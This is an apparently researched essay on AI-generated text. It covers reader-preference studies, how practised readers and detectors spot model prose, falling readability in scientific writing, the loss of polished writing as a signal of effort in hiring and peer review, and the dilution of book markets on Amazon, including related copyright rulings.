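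In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, the newsletter writer Max Read doubts that these quizzes measure preference. He thinks readers want to prefer human writing, so they guess which passage a person wrote and then choose that one. They guess badly because they expect a machine to write awkwardly. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* fits this account. Its participants found the human text easier to read in only about 30% of pairs, yet they tended to assume that the easier text was human.

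For *Bot or not*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University gave each participant one short story by either a person or ChatGPT and told them, truthfully or not, which it was. Participants rated stories higher when they believed a person had written them, as Read would expect, but they also rated the generated stories higher overall. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI* (2026), which describes the published version with 1,682 participants, the advantage was 6% for quality and 8% for how engaging the stories were. Guesses about authorship cannot easily explain this advantage, unless many participants disbelieved the researchers. However, the experiment used only three stories of each kind, so the human stories may have been weak.

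People judged the same creative writing less authentic and less enjoyable when they thought AI had helped write it, according to research described in the University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026). Blind tests therefore probably overstate how much readers would enjoy generated text if they knew its origin.

Length may matter too. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence asked visitors to his blog to rate eight stories of about 350 words each, four by published authors and four by a model. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, readers could not reliably tell which were which and preferred the generated ones. Lawrence (2025) was sure that human authors would win easily with novellas of 20,000 words, but thought that test impossible to run. According to *Fabula* (2026), writers' complaints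 about unedited model fiction include repetition, a lack of subtext and predictable, moralising endings. A reader would notice most of these more in a long story than in a short passage.

### Factual writing

Little of the generated text on the web is literary fiction, and fewer preference experiments cover factual writing. In *Perceived quality of AI-generated and human-written news*, 140 journalism students in China and Vietnam rated generated news higher for the relevance of its headlines (5.60 against 5.00) and for how well it covered the subject (5.47 against 5.15). The gap in readability was tiny. Ratings for accuracy and use of sources did not differ significantly, but the students were giving impressions without checking facts, so a convincing mistake would not have lowered an article's rating.

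Writers often prefer a model's version of their prose to their own. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion, edited a model's version until they were satisfied, and then chose between the two. They chose the model's version in 63% of 4,503 cases. Just over half of those who chose it said it expressed their opinion better than their own paragraph.

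Generated text scores worse than human text on readability formulas, at least in academic writing. *Comparative analysis of text readability and writing styles* found that generated abstracts had a median score of 11.5 on the Flesch scale, where higher means easier, compared with 17.0 for human ones. Both scores are very low. The formula measures only word and sentence length, so a text can seem smooth to a reader and still score badly.

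### How practised readers recognise generated text

Most people do little better than guessing when they try to recognise generated text, as in the experiments that Dibia cites. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgments about news texts and could not reliably tell generated texts from human ones. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such research, reports that university lecturers in a German study did slightly better, correctly identifying 57% of generated texts and 64% of human ones.

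Practice makes people much better at recognising generated text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) showed people articles from publications such as *National Geographic* and *The Wall Street Journal*, mixed with generated articles on the same subjects. Four people who did not use language models for writing recognised 57% of the generated articles and wrongly labelled about 52% of the human ones as generated, though they felt confident in their answers. Five people who often used models for writing recognised 93% and rarely mislabelled a human article. Across all five experiments, the majority vote of these five was wrong about one of 300 articles, even though the models had been told to avoid the usual signs of generated text in some of them.

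The five explained each decision, and the researchers sorted the explanations by the kind of clue. An explanation could mention several.

| Clue | Share of explanations | What the practised readers noticed in generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | Favourite words such as "crucial" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 36% | "Not only … but also", and examples always in threes |
| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | Hardly any mistakes |
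| Originality | 24% | Safe writing without surprises or humour |
| Quotations | 22% | Every speaker sounds formal and alike |
| Clarity | 20% | Too much explanation, or irrelevant detail |

They also noticed smaller habits, such as models preferring "notes" or "explains" where human reporters kept writing "says". Models often named invented people Emily or Sarah, and one of those names appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's.

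Several of these clues, including identical-sounding quotations and needless explanation, are faults by any standard. Others are only habits, and one, correct grammar, is a virtue. But even a harmless habit can become tiresome when it appears on every page. Blind comparisons miss this effect because each participant reads only a few passages. The effect may help explain why Chakrabarty and colleagues found that expert readers were less likely to choose a passage the more strongly a detector marked it as generated, and that this pattern was much weaker among general readers.

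Clues also go out of date. One of the five practised readers treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. When OpenAI's o1-pro model started using them, that reader recognised only 17% of its articles, and none after the researchers told the model to sound more human.

The best detectors still recognise the wording of newer models, but the models' plots seem to have become more like those people invent. *IdeaLens* (2026) tested stories by four models from 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Pangram's latest detector flagged at least 99% of each model's stories. A second program, which judges only an outline of a story's ideas, caught between 51% and 79% of the new models' stories, compared with 97% of stories by five older models. More human-like plots may make the stories better, but the study measured only how easy they were to identify. None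 of the preference experiments described here used models this recent.

### The best generated text and the bulk of it

The preference experiments mostly show what models can do with careful instructions, good material to imitate, or special training. A publisher who puts out thousands of recipes a month probably provides none of these. The results show that generated prose can please readers, but they are much weaker evidence about whether readers like the generated pages they find through search.

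An experiment on story writing, *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, comes somewhat closer to bulk publishing. Participants wrote one story without help and another with a model. When they only approved the model's ideas and outlines, their stories were rated less interesting than their unaided ones, at 4.72 against 4.96. Ratings did not fall in this way when participants supplied the ideas themselves or developed them with the model. The drop was small and only just statistically significant, but a bulk publisher typically gives each page even less attention than these participants did.

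Cheaply generated text can be accurate if it starts from good sources, as in the Naver experiment. A model writing from memory, with nobody checking its output, lacks that advantage.

The choice of human writing for the comparison matters as much. Generated how-to pages compete mainly with hurried articles like Demand Media's, and only rarely with *National Geographic* or Margaret Atwood. A fair test would pair generated pages from real search results with human-written pages returned for the same query. Readers would say whether they found what they needed, and specialists would check the facts. None of these studies did that, so there is good evidence that generated text can read well, but very little on whether the generated pages on the web are worse than the cheap human writing they replace.

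## Whether standards of clear writing are falling

People who say that standards of writing are falling may mean that prose is getting harder to read, that polished prose is no longer a sign of the writer's effort, or that readers and editors have come to accept less clarity. Any of these could be true without the others. A generated page can be easy to read whether or not its author put any effort into it, and readers can put up with dense prose while wishing it were clearer. Researchers have many measurements of how hard prose is to read and a few good ones of how well polish still indicates effort, but very few of what readers expect.

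### What reading-ease scores measure

Most of the evidence on difficulty uses the reading-ease formula that Rudolf Flesch, an advocate of plain English, published in 1948:

206.835 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word

Higher scores mean easier text. By the usual interpretation, a score between 60 and 70 is standard, one between 30 and 50 is difficult, and anything below 30 is very difficult. A text with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores 64.7. Raising the average to 1.6 syllables per word lowers the score by 8.5 points, the same effect as adding more than eight words to the average sentence.

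The score depends only on these two averages, so reversing the order of the words in every sentence doesn't change it. It doesn't reflect whether one sentence follows from another or whether the text repeats itself. It also doesn't reflect what the reader already knows, so "photosynthesis" counts as five syllables for both a botanist and a child.

Readability scores match people's judgments only roughly. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) compared several measures with human ratings in five collections of texts. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ranking, the two Flesch formulas scored between 0.15 and 0.58, and the best language-model ratings reached 0.73.

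### Forty-four years of papers at one conference

Scientists' prose is the easiest to track over time, because conferences and journals keep dated copies of everything they publish. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. Reading ease averaged 37.7 in the 1990s and 32.3 in 2020, then fell below 30 in 2022 and reached 18.6 in 2026.

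| Year | Reading ease | Letters per word | Words per sentence | Passive verbs per 10,000 words | Words before the vocabulary starts to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32.3 | 5.3 | 22.8 | 112 | 94 |
| 2023 | 28.3 | 5.4 | 22.9 | 108 | 92 |
| 2026 | 18.6 | 5.8 | 21.6 | 95 | 129 |

Sentences got slightly shorter, so longer words account for the whole fall in readability. Working backwards through the formula gives an average of about 1.79 syllables per word in 2020 and 1.97 in 2026, or 18 more syllables in every 100 words.

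The decline began before language models could have caused it. Average word length stayed within 0.2 letters of 5.2 from 1982 to 2020. The share of long words started to climb in 2021, in papers submitted in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Papers at the 2024 conference were the first that could have been written with its help. Reading ease fell by about 1.3 points a year between 2020 and 2023, about 2.4 points a year over the next two years, and 5.0 points in 2026. Kosch and colleagues conclude that language models sped up a change that was already under way.

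That reading is reasonable, but the data also fit other explanations. CHI replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, the year long words started to become more common, and the typical paper grew from about 7,900 words in 2020 to 11,000 in 2026. Longer papers did not use longer words than shorter ones from the same period, so length itself is probably not the cause, but authors may have written differently once they no longer had to be brief. The conference also more than doubled in size, which brought in new authors, and the researchers did not track the same people over time. The researchers treat the 2026 figures as provisional because several measures jumped that year. Even without 2026, the score fell by 8.7 points in the five years after 2020, compared with 5.4 between the 1990s and 2020.

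One cause of the lower scores is that authors are leaving out small words. Kosch and colleagues found that "of", "a" and "is" were among the words that declined most, as phrases like "adaptation of the user interface" became "user interface adaptation". Making that change in a sentence of 20 words and 36 syllables removes two words and two syllables and lowers the score from 34.3 to 28.8, although it adds no long words. The lower score is justified in this case, since the reader now has to work out how three nouns fit together.

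By other measures the writing stayed as good or improved. Passive verbs, which style guides discourage, have almost halved since 1982. Vocabulary has become more varied, which is evidence against the idea that models are making everyone write alike. The share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper was about 10% higher from 2021 to 2025 than in the decade before, but it returned to its earlier level in 2026.

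### Richer words and simpler sentences

*Large language models reshape the language of science*, a much larger study, found a similar change across all of science. It used 21.36 million abstracts published between January 2020 and November 2024. The researchers calculated seven measures of vocabulary, such as word length and the share of nouns, and fourteen of sentence structure, such as clause length. They ranked every abstract on each measure and averaged the ranks.

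In 2024 vocabulary in academic journals became sharply more complex while sentences became simpler, across all 26 subject areas and journals of every rank. This continued an older trend. Abstracts in *Nature*, *Science* and one other leading journal had used steadily more complex words since 1950 and increasingly simple sentences since the late 1990s.

An experiment supports the view that language models contributed. Researchers asked models to polish 1,000 abstracts that Chinese scientists had published in 2020. The vocabulary became denser and the sentences simpler across four models, several versions of ChatGPT and three sets of instructions. Abstracts by native English speakers changed in the same direction. Published abstracts changed more among Chinese authors than among British and American ones, as one would expect if Chinese authors used the tools more.

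The trend continued after 2024. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, examined 638,937 abstracts of preprints dated up to April 2026. They fitted a trend line to the months before ChatGPT's release and measured how much the slope changed afterwards. The yearly rise in the school grade needed to read an abstract increased by over half a grade in artificial intelligence and quantitative biology, and by 0.17 of a grade in medicine. Longer words accounted for 80% or more of the change in three of the four fields and just over half in medicine. Hubarava and Ineichen do not attribute these changes to language models, because their method shows only when the trend changed.

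### Whether denser prose is less clear

In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) measured the readability of abstracts from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The average score on a reading-ease formula, where lower means harder to read, fell from about 24 in 1987 to about 13 in 2024. But six language models rated the same abstracts about equally readable until 2022 and more readable after that. Rangarajan and Krishnan think the models are responding to the smooth style that models produce, and that the formula is closer to what readers experience.

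The little evidence from human readers favors machine-edited text. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from language technology papers that predated ChatGPT. The new versions had longer and more complex words. But when 20 specialists rated pairs of these passages, they generally found GPT-3.5's versions more understandable and more exciting, even though some of their comments about the tools were hostile. This was a small pilot with short passages, and specialists can understand long technical words that would stop other readers.

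Non-specialists may well be finding scientific writing harder to understand. Scientific abstracts already used more complex vocabulary than *New York Times* summaries and Reddit posts, and the gap widened in 2024. But none of these studies tested whether non-specialists understand less than they used to. Although there is good evidence that scientific prose has become denser, this only suggests that it has become less clear.

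### Why polish used to show effort

A reader who cannot judge the substance of a text may use its polish as a clue to how much work went into it. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how such a clue, or signal, can be reliable even if it has no value in itself. His main example was education, but the logic applies to a job application:

1. An employer wants an able worker but cannot see who is able.
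2. A proposal tailored to the job takes effort, and able workers can write a good one with less of it.
3. Able workers therefore find a good proposal worth writing, and most other workers do not.
4. Employers learn that good proposals tend to come from able workers and hire accordingly, which keeps the effort worthwhile.

Suppose half the applicants for a job are able. A tailored proposal increases what a worker can expect to earn from applying by $2, and writing one takes $1 worth of an able worker's time and $3 worth of anyone else's. Only able workers write one, so an employer can be certain that the author of a tailored proposal is able. Now suppose a program writes the proposal for five cents. Everyone sends one, and the chance that its sender is able falls back to 50%. The average proposal has improved, but it no longer helps the employer choose.

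Signals like this can stop a market from collapsing in the way Akerlof described, because they let buyers tell good sellers from bad ones. They work only if they are harder for bad sellers to send than for good ones. A tool that makes writing easy for everybody removes that difference, even if it helps every writer.

### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. They used the company's records of about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. In April 2023, the site introduced a tool that writes a proposal in one click, and the records include who used it.

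A language model rated the quality of each proposal by answering nine questions about it, such as whether the worker had understood the task. Five of the questions were about how well the proposal fitted the job, and these counted double. Proposals that workers had copied almost word for word from their earlier ones got no credit for fit. Scores ranged from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores differed from a person's no more than two people's scores differed from each other.

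Galdin and Silbert measured effort as how long a worker took to send an application after first opening the job advertisement. They had usable times for about 70% of applications. Before ChatGPT, the average was less than a minute and a half. The measure is rough, because a worker might open an advertisement and then do something else, but they discarded any time over 12 minutes.

| | Before ChatGPT | Afterwards |
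|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 (11.9 with the site's tool) |
| Change in score when the same worker spent twice as long | up about 0.4 | down about 0.2 with the site's tool |
| Price cut that improved the chance of being hired as much as a typical step up in score | $26 | $15 |
| Did the score predict a five-star result? | Yes | No |

The later figures come from jobs posted after late March 2024, and the "typical step" is one standard deviation of the scores. Before ChatGPT, workers who took longer wrote better proposals, employers preferred those proposals, and their writers were more likely to finish the job with a top rating. Among workers who used the site's tool, those who took longer wrote worse proposals. They may have been editing the machine's text and making it less specific to the job, though the data are not enough to confirm this.

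After ChatGPT's release, hired workers who had spent longer on their applications were still more likely to earn five stars, but employers could no longer see that effort in the proposals. Proposal scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer indicated anything about the worker.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated the effect of losing the signal alone. They modelled the market using data from before ChatGPT and simulated workers competing on price without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to need higher pay, so they were hired less when price counted for more. Visible information such as a worker's reputation on the site helped employers little, because it explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

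The simulation probably overstates what had happened by 2024, because employers still gave some attention to proposals. Average wages fell by 5%, which roughly compensated employers for the weaker workers, and the combined benefit to employers and workers fell by only 1%. The harm fell mainly on able workers, who lost their way of standing out.

### Complex prose and weaker papers

Kusumegi and colleagues found a similar breakdown in science when they studied preprints. They measured complexity by reversing the Flesch score, and used a program trained on word patterns to estimate from each abstract whether a model had helped with the paper. For papers posted from 2023 onwards, they treated publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a sign of quality.

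In all three archives they studied, complex prose was a good sign in unaided papers and a bad one in AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared when they measured syllables per word or the amount of promotional language instead. It also appeared when they repeated the test on 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviewers' scores, including those of rejected papers.

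Under the simple signalling argument, complex prose should have become uninformative about a paper's quality, not a sign of a weak paper. One explanation is that authors with little to report relied most heavily on the models. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe complex generated language as hiding weak contributions. Another is that reviewers recognised the style and marked it down regardless of the science. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. Publication by June 2024 is also a crude test, because many sound papers take longer than 18 months to publish, although the reviewers' scores do not have that problem.

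Either way, reviewers have lost one way to judge how much work is behind a paper. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that a rough draft used to give them an approximate idea.

Before language models, reviewers on average preferred the papers with the lowest reading-ease scores, which makes it hard to treat a low score as a fall in standards. At NeurIPS, however, the most cited tenth of papers scored 2.1 points higher than the least cited tenth. Both relationships may be real, since reviewers and later readers want different things, but neither supports judging a paper by its score.

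### What readers and editors expect

The claim that people are coming to accept less clear writing has the least evidence. Testing this properly would require comparable readers to judge the same texts in different years, and no study has done that. The existing evidence comes from a few experiments on how people respond to machine-generated prose.

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers edited abstracts without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They changed the generated abstracts less and thought them closer to ready for submission. The difference came mostly from properties of the text, such as its readability, and people who trusted AI did not edit more lightly than others. The researchers seem to have applied their usual standard, rather than a lower one, and found that the generated abstracts met it.

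*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a trial with 100 essay writers, in which those who relied heavily on a model felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice. Several of the writers whom Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed changed their standards after learning that they had preferred AI prose, placing less value on polish and more on the writer's intentions and process, which a reader cannot see on the page.

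Readers also still object when they discover that a writer has saved effort. Research summarised in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) found that people who learn a friend used AI to write them a message think the friend made less effort and feel less satisfied with the friendship. Most people do not suspect that a personal message was written with AI until someone tells them, and then they judge the sender insincere. These reactions suggest that people still care, although a message from a friend is a special case.

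CHI removed a reason to be brief when it dropped its page limit, but that was before ChatGPT was released. Rangarajan and Krishnan cite research on medical and ecological journals over seventy years, in which journals that enforced explicit writing guidelines had steadier or improving readability. This suggests that editors' demands affect how people write, though journals that care about clarity may also attract clearer writers.

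In response to the decline in readability, Rangarajan and Krishnan want NeurIPS to try rules in 2027 that demand clearer writing. The rules would limit each abstract to two new acronyms, require a plain-language summary, and set a minimum readability level based on the typical paper of 2022. In the first year, authors whose papers fell below the minimum would get a warning. In later years, such authors would have to revise. An author could defend a difficult passage if simpler words would make it less precise.

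People may also be picking up the models' style unconsciously. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, studied 22.1 million words of unscripted talk from science and technology podcasts before and after ChatGPT's release. They found changes in enough of the words that models use unusually often to suggest the start of a shift in how people speak, but could not say whether exposure to AI had caused it. The habits may not last. In the CHI papers, "delve" became nine times as common between 2022 and 2024 and was back at its old level by 2026. Adopting these words is a change of taste and does not show that anyone has become less careful.

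### How far this applies to the open web

No study has measured how clear readers expect web pages to be, or whether they expect less than before 2022, so the worry that people get used to poor writing and stop minding it is untested for the web.

Evidence on whether web pages are harder to read is thin and points in several directions:

- *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found that the readability of Wikipedia's articles had varied only slightly over the years, with no visible effect from language models, although articles that the researchers had models write were harder to read.
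- *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020) found that the typical privacy policy rose from a school grade of 11.9 in 2000 to 13.2 in 2019 and grew from 876 words in 2009 to 1,522 in 2019, with no help from language models.
- Product reviews near the top of search results were easier to read than those further down.

A web page written to rank in search results has to suit casual searchers, while a scientific abstract has to impress specialists, so there is no reason to expect the same trend in clarity for both. A language model makes an abstract denser when asked to polish it, but will probably use short sentences and plain words when asked for a simple guide to unblocking a sink. That guide may score well on readability tests and still be useless.

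Web writing may be becoming more uniform. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025) found that after ChatGPT's release, the complexity of writing on several online platforms varied less from text to text. Research cited in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* found that when a model rewrites a set of texts, the variation in their complexity shrinks by 21 to 50%. Less variation could mean that good writers have become duller, which would be a fall in standards, or that poor writers have improved, or both.

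The signalling argument probably applies better to some parts of the web than others. It matters little for mass-produced guides, where polish was never much of a signal. Demand Media's editors were already correcting the grammar of $15 articles in 2010, so readers could infer almost nothing about an author's knowledge from a tidy page. The loss is probably greater on forums, personal blogs and customer reviews, where a long, well-organised answer used to suggest that a stranger had cared enough to write it. Readers there are in much the same position as the employers on Freelancer.com, but nobody has recorded how long these strangers spend on their answers or whether readers still trust them.

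## Whether low-quality text is crowding out careful writing

Low-quality text crowds out careful writing if it causes careful writers to publish less, earn less, or lose readers' attention. Books are the best place to check, because Amazon lists new e-books with their readers' ratings and publishers track daily sales. Nobody publishes comparable records for web pages. Two studies of Amazon's books seem to conflict. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were publishing before language models arrived have kept up their output. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that self-published novels without AI text earn less than such novels did in 2023.

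### Whether authors are writing fewer books

Reimers and Waldfogel took a random sample of more than 330,000 of the roughly 10 million e-books that appeared on Amazon between 2020 and 2025. They could not see sales, so they counted each book's ratings, after checking in separate sales records that ratings follow sales closely. Because older books have had longer to collect ratings, they counted on both 6 February and 5 April 2026 and used the growth to estimate how many ratings each book would have six years after release.

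Researchers ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram's detector, and counted a book as containing AI text unless the detector judged the preview fully human. Hardly any books contained AI text before 2023. The share rose to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and over 60% during 2025. A rough check supports the 2025 figure: monthly releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025, so if the number of books without AI text had stayed the same, about two-thirds of new books would contain it.

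Readers used the AI books much less. After adjusting for age and category, those books drew 61% fewer ratings than the others, and their average star rating was lower (4.22 compared with 4.46). The gap narrowed between 2023 and 2025. Much of it comes from differences between the authors who use AI and those who don't. In eight narrow categories that the researchers studied more closely, AI text appeared in more than 40% of the books by authors who started after 2022, but in only about 10% of those by authors who were already publishing. Among the established authors, those whose earlier books had attracted fewer readers used AI more. Among books by the same author, the AI books still did worse, but the gap was only 35 to 40% as large.

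To study established authors, the researchers collected all 479,650 books that appeared from 2008 to 2025 in the same eight categories, which include fantasy, world history and US travel. Authors' output changes over their careers, so the researchers estimated the usual pattern by years since an author's first book, then looked for departures from it. Authors who started between 2010 and 2022 published at a steady rate from 2020 to mid-2023 and at a higher rate from 2024. In the latest version of the study, the researchers add that these authors' output of books without AI text has stayed stable, so the extra books are ones in which the detector found AI text.

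This counts against the idea, which follows from Akerlof's reasoning about used cars, that careful writers are leaving. But Reimers and Waldfogel cite work by Goldberg and Lam that found the opposite for images. On a large online marketplace for stock images, generative tools sharply reduced the supply of images made without AI. Perhaps the difference is that image buyers will accept any suitable picture, whereas many readers look for a particular author.

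The finding about books has several limits:

- A total can hide people who give up. If 20 of 100 authors stop and the other 80 publish a quarter more, the total does not change.
- A book can take a year or more to write, so authors who lost heart in 2025 might not affect the figures until 2026 or 2027.
- A preview covers only the opening. If an author wrote the first chapter and a model wrote the rest, the book would count as having no AI text.

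### What readers gained

Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what books are worth to readers and what readers pay for them. Their estimate of how much AI added to it has changed a good deal since the study's first version.

| Version | What the researchers compared | Estimated gain to readers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Books from before and after language models, in the long run | 25–50% |
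| Summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), May 2026 | The same, at the actual number of releases and at the peak rate | About 5% and about 10% |
| May 2026 revision | All books from 2025, and only those without AI text | About 7% |
| Latest version | No figure in the abstract | "only modestly" |

The January version compared one whole period with another without identifying which books contained AI text, so other changes in the book trade could affect the result. The May revision calculated how much worse off readers would be without the AI books. By that method, readers gained 0.4% from them in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The 2025 figure ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%, depending on how readily a reader would accept one book in place of another. Quantity matters more than quality in all these estimates. According to the NBER summary, readers would have lost 13% if average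 quality had fallen as it did but the number of books had not grown.

The method in the May revision assumes that the books people wrote without AI are the same ones they would have written if the tools had never existed. If AI books discouraged some authors, the true gain would be smaller than estimated and might be a loss. Because the estimate depends on whether crowding out occurred, it cannot help settle that question.

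### What each novel earns

Chakrabarty and colleagues studied a narrower market, self-published genre fiction such as romance, fantasy and crime. They took a random sample of 14,419 novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, leaving out books with practically no sales. One of the five largest publishers supplied daily sales figures up to June 2026. The researchers ran the full text of each novel through Pangram's detector and sorted the novels by the share of passages it did not label as human.

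| Novels | Share of novels | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI text | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Light AI text (up to 25% of passages) | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Substantial AI text (over 25%) | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

These sales cover each novel's first 90 days and any advance orders, and the shares are averages for the whole period. The quarterly share of sales going to novels with substantial AI text rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in spring 2026. Novels without AI text still accounted for 73% of the best-selling 5%.

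A few of the AI novels did very well, and one earned $643,000 on 80,431 copies in a year. Most sold little, and some producers rely on publishing many titles. A writer known as Coral Hart reportedly published more than 200 romances under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 of each. According to Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing*, Bill Johns has 445 books on Amazon, all written by ChatGPT. Johns tries to add ten a week, the most that Amazon allows, and some of his books have never sold a copy. Of the 385 authors in the sample who kept publishing novels with substantial AI text after their first, 287 increased their monthly output.

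Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of novels in the sample that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold. Average quarterly revenue per selling novel therefore fell to about 46% of its earlier level (8.9 ÷ 19.2).

Much of that fall could come from the sample keeping old novels as it adds new ones. It contains nothing from before January 2023, so every novel in it was new in the first quarter, and new novels usually sell best. Three years later most of them were old. Suppose that 100 novels come out every quarter, and that each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $400 in every later one. By the thirteenth quarter there are 1,300 novels on sale, 100 earning $1,000 and 1,200 earning $400, for an average of $446. Average revenue has fallen to 45% of its starting level, although each new novel earns as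 much as the first ones did.

Chakrabarty and colleagues dealt with this by comparing novels released in 2023 with those released in 2025, counting only each novel's revenue from advance orders and its first 90 days on sale. Old novels cannot pull down the later average, because each novel counts only while it is new. Revenue per selling novel still fell in six of the eight groups of genres. Among novels without AI text it fell in seven of the eight, so poorly selling AI novels are not the only reason the average declined. The evidence supports a fall in new novels' earnings, but the 46% figure overstates how much of it AI could have caused.

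Changes in the makeup of the group without AI text probably do not explain the fall in earnings either. Reimers and Waldfogel found that less successful authors were the most likely to take up AI. If the same is true of self-published novelists, the less successful ones leaving the group should have raised the average earnings of those who remained.

Other findings fit the dilution argument less well. Revenue per novel rose in 2024 for all three groups before it fell, although AI text was already spreading that year. Fantasy, the supernatural and horror was the only group of genres in which novels without AI text earned more in 2025 than in 2023 (35% more). AI text reached this group last and least, which Chakrabarty and colleagues take as a sign that AI, rather than a general trend, caused the falls elsewhere. However, a fashion for fantasy would produce the same pattern, and a single group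 is weak evidence.

Among the top 25 places in each genre, novels without AI text held about 88% where AI novels were rarest among new releases and about 63% where they were most common. Part of this difference arises because the list has only 25 places, so an AI novel that enters it pushes another out even if the other sells as many copies as before.

The loss was steeper in genres where more novels belonged to Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Amazon pays authors from a shared monthly fund in proportion to the pages subscribers read. If the fund is $1,000 and subscribers read 100,000 pages, an author who wrote 10,000 of those pages receives $100. If subscribers also read 25,000 pages of AI novels and the fund stays the same, she receives $80, even though her readers have read just as much. The sales records do not separate these page reads from ordinary purchases, so the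 study cannot show how often this happens.

### How both studies can be right

Reimers and Waldfogel measured how many books established authors publish, and Chakrabarty and colleagues measured what each new novel earns. If an author publishes two novels a year and her earnings from each fall from $5,000 to $4,000, her income drops by 20% while her output stays the same. If she responds by writing three novels a year that earn $3,500 each, she makes $10,500, slightly more than her original $10,000, but for 50% more work. Authors can therefore publish more because each book earns less. Many authors write for reasons other than money, and they may carry on for years at a loss.

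One disagreement between the studies is harder to explain. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that the average readership of books without AI text stayed about constant from 2020 to 2025. If readership of self-published genre fiction also held steady, those novels could have earned less only if their prices fell. But the average covers 30 categories, including cookery and law, and includes traditionally published books, whose authors benefit from publishers and reputations. A decline among self-published novelists might not show up in it. Nobody has yet applied both measures to the same books.

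Neither study establishes what caused the changes it found. Chakrabarty and colleagues call their comparisons associational, since genres differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI. Reimers and Waldfogel observed authors' output during the years when AI books multiplied, but they cannot know how much those authors would have published otherwise. The category "no AI text" is also a poor stand-in for careful writing, because it includes hurried novels written by people and may exclude a novel that a conscientious author revised with a model.

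Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of a novel consists of rare expressions, which they define as runs of five or more words that occur in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a very large copy of the web. One example is "my stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water". Among the 200 top earners in each group, these expressions made up 41.6% of the text of novels with substantial AI text and 37.2% of novels without it. In 200 novels that had won or been nominated for literary prizes, the figure was 19.1%. By this measure, the self-published best-sellers written by people are much closer to the AI ones than to the prize novels. If AI is displacing any books in this market, they are mostly formulaic fiction, though some of that may be careful work of its kind.

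### Market dilution in the courts

The fall in earnings also matters legally, because American courts are deciding whether AI companies may train models on books without permission. US law allows some copying as "fair use", and one of the four factors judges weigh is the effect on the market for the copied work. They usually consider whether people buy the copy instead of the original. Under the theory of market dilution, a model can harm authors even if its output copies nobody, because it produces so many competing works. The US Copyright Office accepted this theory in a 2025 report. In a passage quoted on the copyright blog Copyhype, it warned that thousands of AI-generated romance novels would reduce sales of the human-written ones on which the models had trained.

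In June 2025, two federal judges in California disagreed about whether copyright law should protect authors from competing works produced by models trained on their books. In a case against Anthropic, William Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well, since that also produces competing works. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person can use a model to produce countless books in a fraction of the time. The Mass Law Blog quotes his view that such systems could "flood the market". He still ruled for Meta. According to Transformer's *The AI copyright question has no easy answers*, he thought the authors' evidence of market dilution was too weak to affect the outcome.

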